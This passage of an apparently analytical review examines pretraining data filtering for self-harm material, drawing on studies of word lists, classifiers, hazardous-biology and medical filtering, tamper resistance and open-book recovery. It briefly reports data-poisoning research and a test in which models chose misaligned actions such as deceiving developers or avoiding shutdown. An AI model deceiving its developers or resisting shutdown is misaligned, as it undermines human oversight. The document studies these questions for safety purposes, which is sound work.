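A large-model judge reads the page with written definitions and examples, and reasons about which label fits. It would probably classify the guideline as clinical and keep it, including the figure for drug X. If the developer changed the definition from harmful intent to usable information, the judge would flag the page because of that figure, and the whole guideline would be removed from the corpus. A more capable judge can't solve this, because the page contains both clinical guidance and information usable for self-harm. To separate them, the developer would have to cut or rewrite the sensitive passage instead of keeping or removing the whole page.

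Models built for safety checks can also share the weaknesses of word lists. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three such models, each with 8 billion weights, on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Two of the models agreed moderately with a simple list of sexual words, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 91.3% of those that the safety models flagged and 88.5% of those that four pretraining filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these shares would probably be lower for flagged text in general.

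All these filters work less well outside English. Mendu and colleagues studied only English pages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the web's many languages and cultural bias in moderation among the obstacles to filtering.

Available compute limits how much text a large model can judge. The classifier that Minder and colleagues used scored 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). A 35-billion-parameter model needed about 13,000 GPU-hours to write short comments on 51 million documents, roughly a tenth of a corpus with less than half as many tokens. Developers can save compute by running a simpler filter first and a better one only on the pages it flags. In the *Deep Ignorance* (2025) work on hazardous biology, a word list alone removed 9.36% of the documents in the last stage of pretraining. Adding a classifier to re-examine the flagged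 documents reduced this to 4.96%.

### What filters have removed in practice

C4's creators built the corpus from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and dropped every page that contained any word from a crude list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions to see what effect the list had.

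The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21%. The removed pages were on average about three times as long as the ones that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. A rule like this is especially likely to remove long documents such as textbooks and clinical guidelines.

The researchers also sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, and some of the others consisted of scientific, medical and health text. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

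In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on the same text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl and used public databases of notable people to identify people named in them. They then counted how many mentions of these people each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" to describe people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries.

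| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
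| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters, which target harmful text, nearly always removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Some of these removals were not mistakes, since the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, and a developer may well want to exclude pornography. Stranisci and colleagues found a similar pattern for transgender people. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual words matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

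The last two filters in the table select for quality and are poor at removing harm. The Reddit-based filter discarded 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those the harm filters had flagged, so it kept harmful sentences more often than ordinary ones.

The harm filters also flagged different text. The profanity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. A developer therefore can't assume that a general "toxicity" filter covers self-harm just because it removes some text. None of these studies measured how much text about overdose or suicide prevention the filters removed, and a count limited to notable people is weak evidence about patients.

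### Why rare targets make filtering expensive

Even an accurate filter can remove more legitimate documents than harmful ones if the harmful ones are rare. Suppose a corpus holds 100,000 documents with practical instructions for self-harm and 5 million legitimate documents on the same subjects, such as guidelines, research papers and prevention leaflets. The cautious filter in the table removes 95% of the harmful documents and 2% of the legitimate ones. The strict filter removes 99% of the harmful documents and 10% of the legitimate ones.

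| Filter | Instructive removed | Legitimate removed | Instructive left | Share of removals that were instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 49% |
| Strict | 99,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Strict, then cautious on whatever it flags | 94,050 | 10,000 | 5,950 | 90% |

Switching from the cautious filter to the strict one removes 4,000 more instructive documents and 400,000 more legitimate ones, or 100 legitimate documents for each instructive one. Using both filters in sequence would work far better if their mistakes were unrelated. But both might wrongly flag a medical guideline full of doses and symptoms, which would make the improvement smaller.

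The average also doesn't show which kinds of documents are lost. Suppose 100,000 of the 5 million legitimate documents are detailed toxicology. If half of the cautious filter's false positives are in this group, the filter would remove 50,000 of these documents, or half of the detailed toxicology, while the developer would report a loss of 2% of legitimate text. As with exam scores, the developer would need a separate false-positive rate for the retained domain closest to the filtered material.

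Recall is harder to measure. A random sample of 1,000 documents from this corpus would contain only about 20 instructive ones. The cautious filter would miss one of these on average, and the strict filter would probably miss none. To tell the two filters apart, people would have to read and label a much larger sample, or one chosen to include more harmful pages.

Recall also measures the share of instructive documents removed rather than the share of facts, so the model may still learn a figure for drug X that is repeated across the 5,000 instructive documents that remain.

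### What developers say they remove

Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 don't reveal whether they already filter self-harm text. The only purpose of data filtering stated in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is to reduce personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU's AI Act, describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety" and says OpenAI may use keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files to exclude illegal content. Instructions for self-harm aren't necessarily illegal, so those measures may not cover them.

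Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* is more specific and names pornographic content, violent content and child sexual abuse material. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers back to it. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its methods but doesn't name the harms the classifiers target. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work, which suggests that Beam's developers had no dedicated self-harm filter.

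None of these descriptions mentions self-harm text, though a developer might still remove some of it under a heading such as "safety" or "violent content". When the companies discuss self-harm, they focus on how the finished model behaves. OpenAI tests how GPT-6 Astra responds when signs of risk emerge gradually over a conversation. Anthropic found that some of its new model's responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse, and largely dealt with this by changing the instructions given to the model in its app.

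Image generators provide some indirect evidence. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that the rate of nudity in generated images stayed flat over time while the rate of self-harm images rose. The researchers consider this consistent with developers filtering sexual material and leaving other categories largely alone, but they note that newer models might score higher simply because their images are more realistic.

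Vague disclosure is common. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of harm filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They also found that recent reports tend to describe their filters less fully than some earlier ones. AIAL, a group that grades the summaries the EU mandates, marked down Google's summary for its Gemma 4 models mainly for giving general information where detail was required.

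### The censorship objection

The tools that remove self-harm instructions can also remove political history. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make models safer are unintentionally building tools for censors, including pretraining filtering. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies filter "problematic" information out of their training data and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". Some Western models also give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, which they attribute to the Chinese government's influence on the text available for training.

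Of the methods compared, filtering needs the most computing power but changes the model most deeply. A user can see a refusal and may find a way round it. If a filtered model gives a vague or wrong answer, the user can't easily tell whether somebody removed the subject or the model never learned it well. Filtering's lasting effect makes it attractive for removing self-harm methods, but would also make it attractive to a censor.

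Ball and Hackemann's argument isn't a good reason to leave self-harm instructions in a corpus. Governments that want to censor models already have the tools, and Ball and Hackemann themselves want alignment research to continue, with better auditing and more competition between models. Their argument is stronger against vague categories. A developer could stretch "harmful content" to cover advice for drug users or teenagers' accounts of depression, and few people outside the company would notice. A filter can also suppress text by and about minorities without anyone intending it, as C4's word list did.

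Developers could answer much of the objection by publishing what each filter targets and how often it wrongly removes text on each subject. They couldn't safely publish the removed pages, since a list of self-harm instructions would be dangerous. Outside auditors would have to inspect those pages in confidence.

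## Filtering whole documents: experiments on hazardous biology and weapons knowledge

Comparing models trained with and without the filtered text shows what a filter stops a model from learning, which a count of the removed pages can't show. The best-known public comparisons concern science that could help somebody make a weapon. They show that filtering can remove specialised knowledge, but the researchers didn't set out to measure the clinical knowledge that a self-harm filter would put at risk.

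### Training a model without hazardous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text from about 410 million documents, then on a final 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and practice questions. The models differed only in how the researchers had filtered this text.

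The researchers targeted a proxy domain that is harmless enough to discuss openly, rather than real instructions for a weapon. WMDP-Bio is a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, written by experts, about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Its makers also supply 24,453 scientific papers containing this kind of knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

The first stage of the filter was a blocklist. A large language model extracted technical terms from the hazardous papers and kept the 6,178 it classified as pointing to hazardous biology on their own. The blocklist flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents re-examined the flagged documents and let through those it classified as harmless. Filtering the whole corpus added less than 1% to the computation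 needed for training.

The researchers made little use of the classifier for the two main filtered models. For both, they filtered the web text with the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist in the final stage too, while the "weak" filter added the classifier there. The researchers also trained models with the classifier in the main stage.

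| Filter on web text | Filter in final stage | Hazardous biology: multiple choice | Hazardous biology: likelihood | MMLU (general exam) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
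| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both hazardous-biology tests. On the original benchmark, a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. For the multiple-choice column, the researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. For the likelihood column, they gave the model each question without the options and checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability.

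On the likelihood test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The researchers suspect that models can pick up general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the remaining lead. The rest may be knowledge that the filter missed.

A partial loss like this protects better against weapons than against self-harm. Suppose a filtered model has a 50% chance of being able to supply any given hazardous fact, and a weapon requires ten independent facts. The chance that the model can supply all ten is about one in a thousand. If a single sentence is enough to endanger a person in crisis, the chance that the model can supply it is still 50%.

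### What happened to ordinary biology and medicine

The researchers report no apparent loss of ability outside biology. Three of their four general tests could hardly have shown a loss of medical knowledge, because they cover physical common sense, everyday situations and predicting the last word of a passage. The fourth, MMLU, covers 57 subjects. The researchers used high-school and college biology for the biology score and 53 other subjects for the general score.

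Both scores left out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap heavily with the hazardous questions. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that unrelated knowledge survived. But of the exam subjects the model was meant to retain, these two are the closest to the filtered material, so they were the most likely to be damaged. Neither score could show how much harmless virology the model had lost.

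The remaining medical subjects, such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine, were averaged in with law, history and philosophy. If all 53 subjects counted equally, a 10-point fall in four of them would lower the general score by less than 0.8 points.

The score for the whole exam did fall by 1.7 points under the strong filter, which EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* calls a slight regression. If subjects are weighted equally, that could mean a small loss in every subject or a loss of 24 points in each of just four. The fall could also be partly due to chance. Under the weak filter, the score for predicting the last word of a passage rose from 47% to 54%, which accounts for nearly all the improvement in that model's average. Removing biology papers is unlikely to have caused that rise, so other scores may also vary by a point or two between training runs for reasons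 unrelated to the filter.

These models also had little medical knowledge to lose. The unfiltered model scored 45% on an exam where guessing gets 25%, and the researchers say they didn't try to match the best models of that size. A current model has far more knowledge of rare poisonings, so the same filter could do damage that couldn't be detected in this experiment.

The removed documents are more concerning. On a test set drawn mostly from scientific papers, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Those figures imply that it also flagged about half of the harmless ones, which were mostly general biology. Adding the classifier didn't solve this. A sample of what the weak filter removed in the final stage included a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a study of liver disease, an encyclopaedia article on combining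 antibiotics and an account of a cancelled basketball tournament. The researchers think the false-positive rate was probably high, though they didn't measure it on the corpus.

Repetition is the most likely reason a filter could remove so much legitimate biology with so little effect on the scores. Textbook biology appears in so many documents that a model can learn it from the ones that remain, whereas a fact that appears only in specialist papers can be lost when those papers are removed. If a self-harm filter made similar mistakes, the model would probably still learn the usual dose of a common medicine, but it might not learn the treatment for a rare poisoning.

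### How a fall of three points becomes a 33% reduction

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment at Anthropic, which tried to remove knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and the other on the same amount of unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a relative reduction of 33%.

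The percentage refers to the model's lead over guessing, which would score 25%. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the lead survives as follows:

(filtered accuracy − chance) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − chance) = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing. Measuring this lead makes sense for a multiple-choice test, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the answers right. But the lead was small even before filtering, so the result is imprecise. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are independent standard errors, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%.

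By the same formula, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 50% of the lead on the multiple-choice test and 84% on the likelihood test. The two experiments used different models, filters and selections of questions, so the comparison doesn't show which filter was better. Neither result comes close to guaranteeing that a particular fact has been removed from the model.

Chen and colleagues varied the score at which their filter removed a document. When they made the filter too aggressive, performance suffered most on chemistry and biology exam questions, and much less on prose, code and the general exam. This is what we would expect if filtering first damages the retained subjects closest to the removed material. At the setting they chose, performance didn't drop significantly on any of the harmless tests, but they didn't test medicine separately.

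They also found that a classifier's test score was a poor guide to its value as a filter. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some. The harmless examples were a model's answers to ordinary science questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions, written by a version of the model that didn't refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harmful content, told them apart best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller model they trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

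Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after the small classifier. The combined filter didn't reduce hazardous knowledge. The score on the hazardous questions rose slightly, and the small classifier worked better alone. The researchers suggest that real web pages differ too much from the generated documents, and that a short written definition may not capture what counts as harmful.

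A developer of a self-harm filter could easily repeat this mistake. Generated examples might contrast a page of instructions with a page of medical advice, but a real poisons handbook contains facts that belong in both categories. A high score on clear-cut examples is weak evidence of how the filter handles such pages. The better test is to train models on the filtered corpus and compare their knowledge, even if the developer can afford only small models.

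### What changes as models grow

Small experiments are a useful guide only if their results hold for larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. These models predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and biologists can use the predictions to estimate whether a mutation will impair a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

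Filtering reduced accuracy on viral proteins more in larger models. One test measured the correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the researchers removed all viral proteins from training. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

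This means that experiments on small models may underestimate the benefit of filtering out self-harm instructions. They may also underestimate the damage to medical knowledge. If a larger model learns more toxicology from the same specialist papers, it also loses more when a filter removes them by mistake.

The effect was also fairly specific. In models with 650 million weights, removing only some virus families from the training data mainly harmed predictions about those families. A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broad one, since removing 42 times as many sequences made the increase in prediction error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as large.

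A self-harm filter probably could not be as precise. Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so the researchers could find nearly all the viral ones without a fallible classifier. Web pages have no labels separating clinical facts from usable instructions. The score for non-viral proteins was an average across many kinds of protein, so a loss among those most similar to viral ones might not show. The exact trend is also uncertain, because cost limited Maiwald and colleagues to one training run for each combination of size and filter.

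Errors in the filter may matter more as models grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of bad documents in a training corpus. The number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as the models grew, even though larger models train on more text. If documents that a filter misses have a similar effect, developers of larger models will need more accurate classifiers to get the same protection.

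### Whether later training restores the knowledge

The main claim of *Deep Ignorance* is that filtering lasts longer than safeguards added after pretraining. To test this, the researchers trained the finished models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still scored below the unfiltered model. Models protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, recovered the hazardous knowledge after much less training.

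EleutherAI's summary calls this tamper resistance rather than robustness, because the researchers expect that enough good data would eventually restore the knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing time for one such training run on the 6.9-billion-weight model would cost about $50. In their own experiment, training on the removed viral proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

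*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model's advantage can disappear under a slightly different attack.

A shortage of suitable data may still slow down an attacker seeking weapons knowledge. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of genuinely dangerous papers would be harder to assemble. Data scarcity offers no such protection for self-harm methods, because the missing information may fit in a paragraph.

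The results of harmless training are more relevant to self-harm. When the researchers trained the filtered models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the models' hazardous-biology scores didn't change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A developer who trains an open-weight model on casual conversation for a companion app might accidentally weaken its refusals, but probably wouldn't teach it instructions that were never in its corpus. Training on medical text could restore clinical facts such as the figure for drug X.

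The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by having a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixing the results into the final stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the false papers still familiarised the model with the subject. Doing the same with overdose information would be a poor idea in any case, since a model that had learned false thresholds could give them to a nurse.

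### Information supplied in the prompt

Shumailov and colleagues argued that a prompt can restore what a developer has removed from a model. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a hazardous paper. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, while the open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it. Filtering had removed the facts but left most of the ability to understand them. Circuit breaking worked better in this open-book test because it also impaired the model's use of the abstract. But none of the safeguards withstood the combination of further training on hazardous papers and open-book testing.

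A chatbot that searches the web could therefore regain much of the knowledge that filtering removed. But the model in the experiment always received the right passage, while a real search might return something irrelevant or a page from a crisis service.

The researchers point out that a person with a search tool could find the information without the model. This is a fair reason to think the model adds little for a would-be weapons maker. The argument is weaker for someone in crisis, because a chatbot can pick out the relevant sentence and present it in the middle of a distressed conversation, without the person having to look through search results.

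The same ability could help preserve medical competence if, as the researchers suggest, a company gave only trusted users access to a restricted database. The open-book result suggests a filtered model could understand a hospital's poisons reference. It doesn't show that the model could apply the reference to a patient who has taken several drugs at an unknown time, because each test question had its answer in a single short passage.

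### Does the result extend to self-harm?

Other teams had found that removing toxic text from training data could leave a model more vulnerable to some attacks. *Deep Ignorance* examined a pair of models from one of those teams, each with 1.7 billion weights. The model trained without toxic and harmful text was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, but much easier to manipulate with examples of compliance in the prompt.

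They propose an explanation for the difference. Filtering can suppress precise knowledge, such as technical biology, that comes from a small share of the training documents. It works poorly on propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with anything, because these require only a certain style of response. A model can pick up that style from many kinds of text, and it may need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

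The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect, because the biology models and the toxicity models came from different teams and differed in size, filtering and later training. A direct test would remove each kind of text separately from the same corpus and compare the effects.

A later experiment suggests that the division isn't absolute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems influences how a model behaves as an AI assistant, using the same unfiltered model as their baseline. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained without most discussion of AI.

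Filtering therefore changed a propensity, but adding text worked much better. When Tice and colleagues kept the discussion of AI and added invented stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. The added text made up about 1% of the corpus. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% baseline may reflect confusion more than a preference, though the 9% is harder to explain by confusion.

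If encouragement to self-harm behaves similarly, a developer might gain more by adding examples of good responses to people in crisis than by deleting every bad one. Nobody seems to have tested this. Choosing between two written options is much easier than responding well to a distressed person over a long conversation.

The hypothesis sets two conditions, precision and rarity, and many facts about self-harm methods meet only the first. The expected effects in the table are inferred from the biology experiments.

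| Kind of material | Is it precise? | How widespread is it? | Expected effect of filtering documents | Expected cost to medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical planning | Yes | Probably in relatively few documents | Large, if a classifier can recognise it | Small |
| Danger threshold for a common drug | Yes | Leaflets, handbooks, research and news | Small, unless the filter also removes medical text | Large |
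| Danger threshold for a rarely used drug | Yes | A few specialist sources | Large | Large for poisons advice |
| Relative danger of several drugs | Partly | Spread over many studies | Uncertain, because a model may work it out | Large for prescribing |
| Encouragement | No | Spread over many kinds of writing | Probably limited | Small |

Studies of how models learn support the distinction between common and rare facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in frequency improves recall by a similar amount. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for invented facts, whose number of repetitions the researchers could control.

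Suppose 20,000 documents give the threshold for a common drug, X, and 200 give the threshold for a rare drug, Y. A filter that removes 95% of each group leaves 1,000 documents about X and 10 about Y. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* cites an earlier experiment with artificial data in which 1,000 repetitions were enough for near-perfect memorisation. Models seem to learn more slowly from natural text, so that number is only a rough guide. Even so, the filtered model might well know the threshold for X but not for Y.

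The filter would have to remove 99.95% of the documents about drug X to leave only 10, and it would lose nearly every leaflet and handbook that mentions the figure. The developer would be discarding a great deal of ordinary medical text to remove a fact that anybody can read on a packet insert. Information about drug Y would be much easier to remove, but a poisons adviser is more likely to need help with a drug that few colleagues have seen.

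Document filtering is therefore best suited to pages devoted to practical instruction, which, like the specialist biology papers, are precise and fairly rare. It is a poor way to remove a single figure from a long clinical document because, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues, it has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch a short passage.

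## Filtering out medicine itself: experiments on tokens, documents and suppression

Two research teams have tried to keep medicine out of a language model while letting it learn biology. A developer who wanted to remove only self-harm instructions would need the model to keep its medical knowledge. A filtered model that does no better than chance on a medical licensing exam is therefore a success in these experiments, but it would be a serious failure for that developer.

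The results are still useful as an analogy, with medicine standing for the self-harm material to remove and biology for the medical knowledge to keep. The analogy probably makes the task look too easy, because biology overlaps less with medicine than overdose treatment does with instructions for self-harm. However, a self-harm filter would remove far less text than a filter for all of medicine, so it would have less opportunity to do damage.

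### Labelling words instead of pages

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights from scratch for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, because even their largest models learned too little medicine from ordinary web text to be worth testing.

The experiments filtered individual tokens because medical text is scattered across the corpus. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore discards about one non-medical token for every medical one, and it leaves medical sentences in the documents it keeps.

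Millions of tokens were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They had Claude describe each feature and classify it as medical or not, which gave 600 medical features. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. They then gave the same label to any token next to a medical one if it activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this step until the labels stopped changing. The repeated step was meant to cover a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", and not only its last word.

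Running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because a word like "virus" may come from a page about infections or one about computer security. On educational web pages, it matched the autoencoder's labels with an F1 score of 0.894.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. In removal, the model sees a placeholder instead of each medical token. Masking keeps the sentences readable, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens. Removal suppressed medical knowledge more strongly than masking did.

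Their definition of medicine covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and drugs. It excludes psychiatry, mental illness, public health and epidemiology, so most writing on suicide prevention fell outside what they were trying to remove. The second team used almost the same definition. Toxicology falls largely within both definitions. Neither team tested whether its models still knew anything about suicide prevention.

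### How much medicine the models lost

For the largest model, Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine with token removal, compared with about 30-fold with document filtering. This measure is based on loss, a model's average error when it predicts text that it didn't train on. Suppose that training a filtered model takes an amount of computation C_f. The researchers measure the model's loss on medical articles, then use the results of their unfiltered models to estimate C_b, the computation that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is:

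C_f ÷ C_b

The filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. This ratio compares training computation, not medical knowledge. Computation in these experiments grew roughly with the square of model size, because larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so the equivalent unfiltered model would be about 84 times smaller (the square root of 7,000), with about 22 million weights. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure probably comes from extending the trend line below it. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 330 million weights.

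Loss also makes masking look good, because masking acts directly on the errors that loss measures. The researchers therefore also tested their largest models on exam questions. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other sciences or the humanities. The biology score is an average over general questions, so it may hide a larger drop in topics close to medicine. The researchers counted virology and medical genetics, the exam subjects closest to the boundary, as medicine.

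The models also answered consumer health questions in their own words, and Claude graded the answers. Token filtering made the answers much less relevant and coherent. It reduced correctness about tenfold according to the paper's text, or up to twentyfold according to a figure caption. Document filtering harmed the answers less.

The filtered models often produced confident nonsense when they lacked information. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one of them described both as a lack of heat. A model that had never learned the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous might invent one. An invented figure could mislead a parent whose child has swallowed a tablet, and it wouldn't reliably protect a person in crisis. A developer would have to train the filtered model to decline such questions or refer the user to a poison centre.

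### What happens when the labels are wrong

To find out how much classification errors matter, Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels at random. The classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens to begin with. If a classifier is right with probability *a* and each label then flips with probability *r*, the new error rate is:

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

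With *a* at 0.89 and *r* at 0.10, the error rate rises from 11% to about 19%. A small increase from a low error rate made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect.

Random flips spread the losses thinly over every subject, whereas the errors of a real self-harm classifier would probably be concentrated in toxicology.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the score at which the filter removes a token, which catches more of the target but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that, under heavy filtering, larger models came closer to the goal of poor medical performance and good general performance. They suggest that a sufficiently large model can learn enough from the harmless text that remains. But heavier filtering also worsened both medical and general performance at any given model size, and even a large model can't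 learn about a rare treatment if the filter has removed every passage about it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* compared a weak and a strict document filter for removing biology. The strict filter removed more biological knowledge, which the researchers attribute to the filter also removing more text from neighbouring subjects. Both filtered models were slightly better than the unfiltered one at predicting general text, because they had spent more of their training on it. A filtered model can therefore improve on general text while getting worse at the retained subject closest to the one removed.

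The medical experiments also didn't have to find a rare target. When the second team reproduced the token filter, the filter's most balanced setting hid 9.2% of the corpus. Instructions for self-harm are presumably far rarer, so a self-harm classifier would need a far lower false-positive rate than a medical one to achieve the same precision.

Getting labels may be easier than this suggests. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. A larger token classifier trained on the output of a small, inaccurate one could become more accurate than the small one, while document classifiers got worse when trained this way. Experts could therefore label sentences in a modest sample of text instead of labelling every word, though they would still have to agree on which sentences a clinician needs.

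### Whether a filtered model can recognise what it is missing

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering out medical knowledge makes a model worse at handling health questions. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused hardly any more of the ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

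The researchers think that the token-filtered model had an easy task because it only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't. Similarly, if a self-harm filter removed practical instructions from the training data, a model might learn to treat questions about them as unfamiliar and respond with crisis support.

Rathi and Radford used simple classifiers to distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease, based on the internal activity of models with 61 million weights. The classifiers did much worse with token-filtered models than with unfiltered or document-filtered ones, although they could still separate each subfield from non-medical text. The researchers conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several parts of a removed subject.

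For self-harm, those parts might be a parent's question about a swallowed tablet, a nurse's question about treatment and a person's plan to die. All three may mention drug X. A model that has lost this whole area might refuse all of them, or fail to distinguish the plan to die from the other two. But the subfield test used only the smallest models. Larger filtered models were better at separating medical from non-medical text, so they might also be better at separating subfields.

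### Training against the removed text

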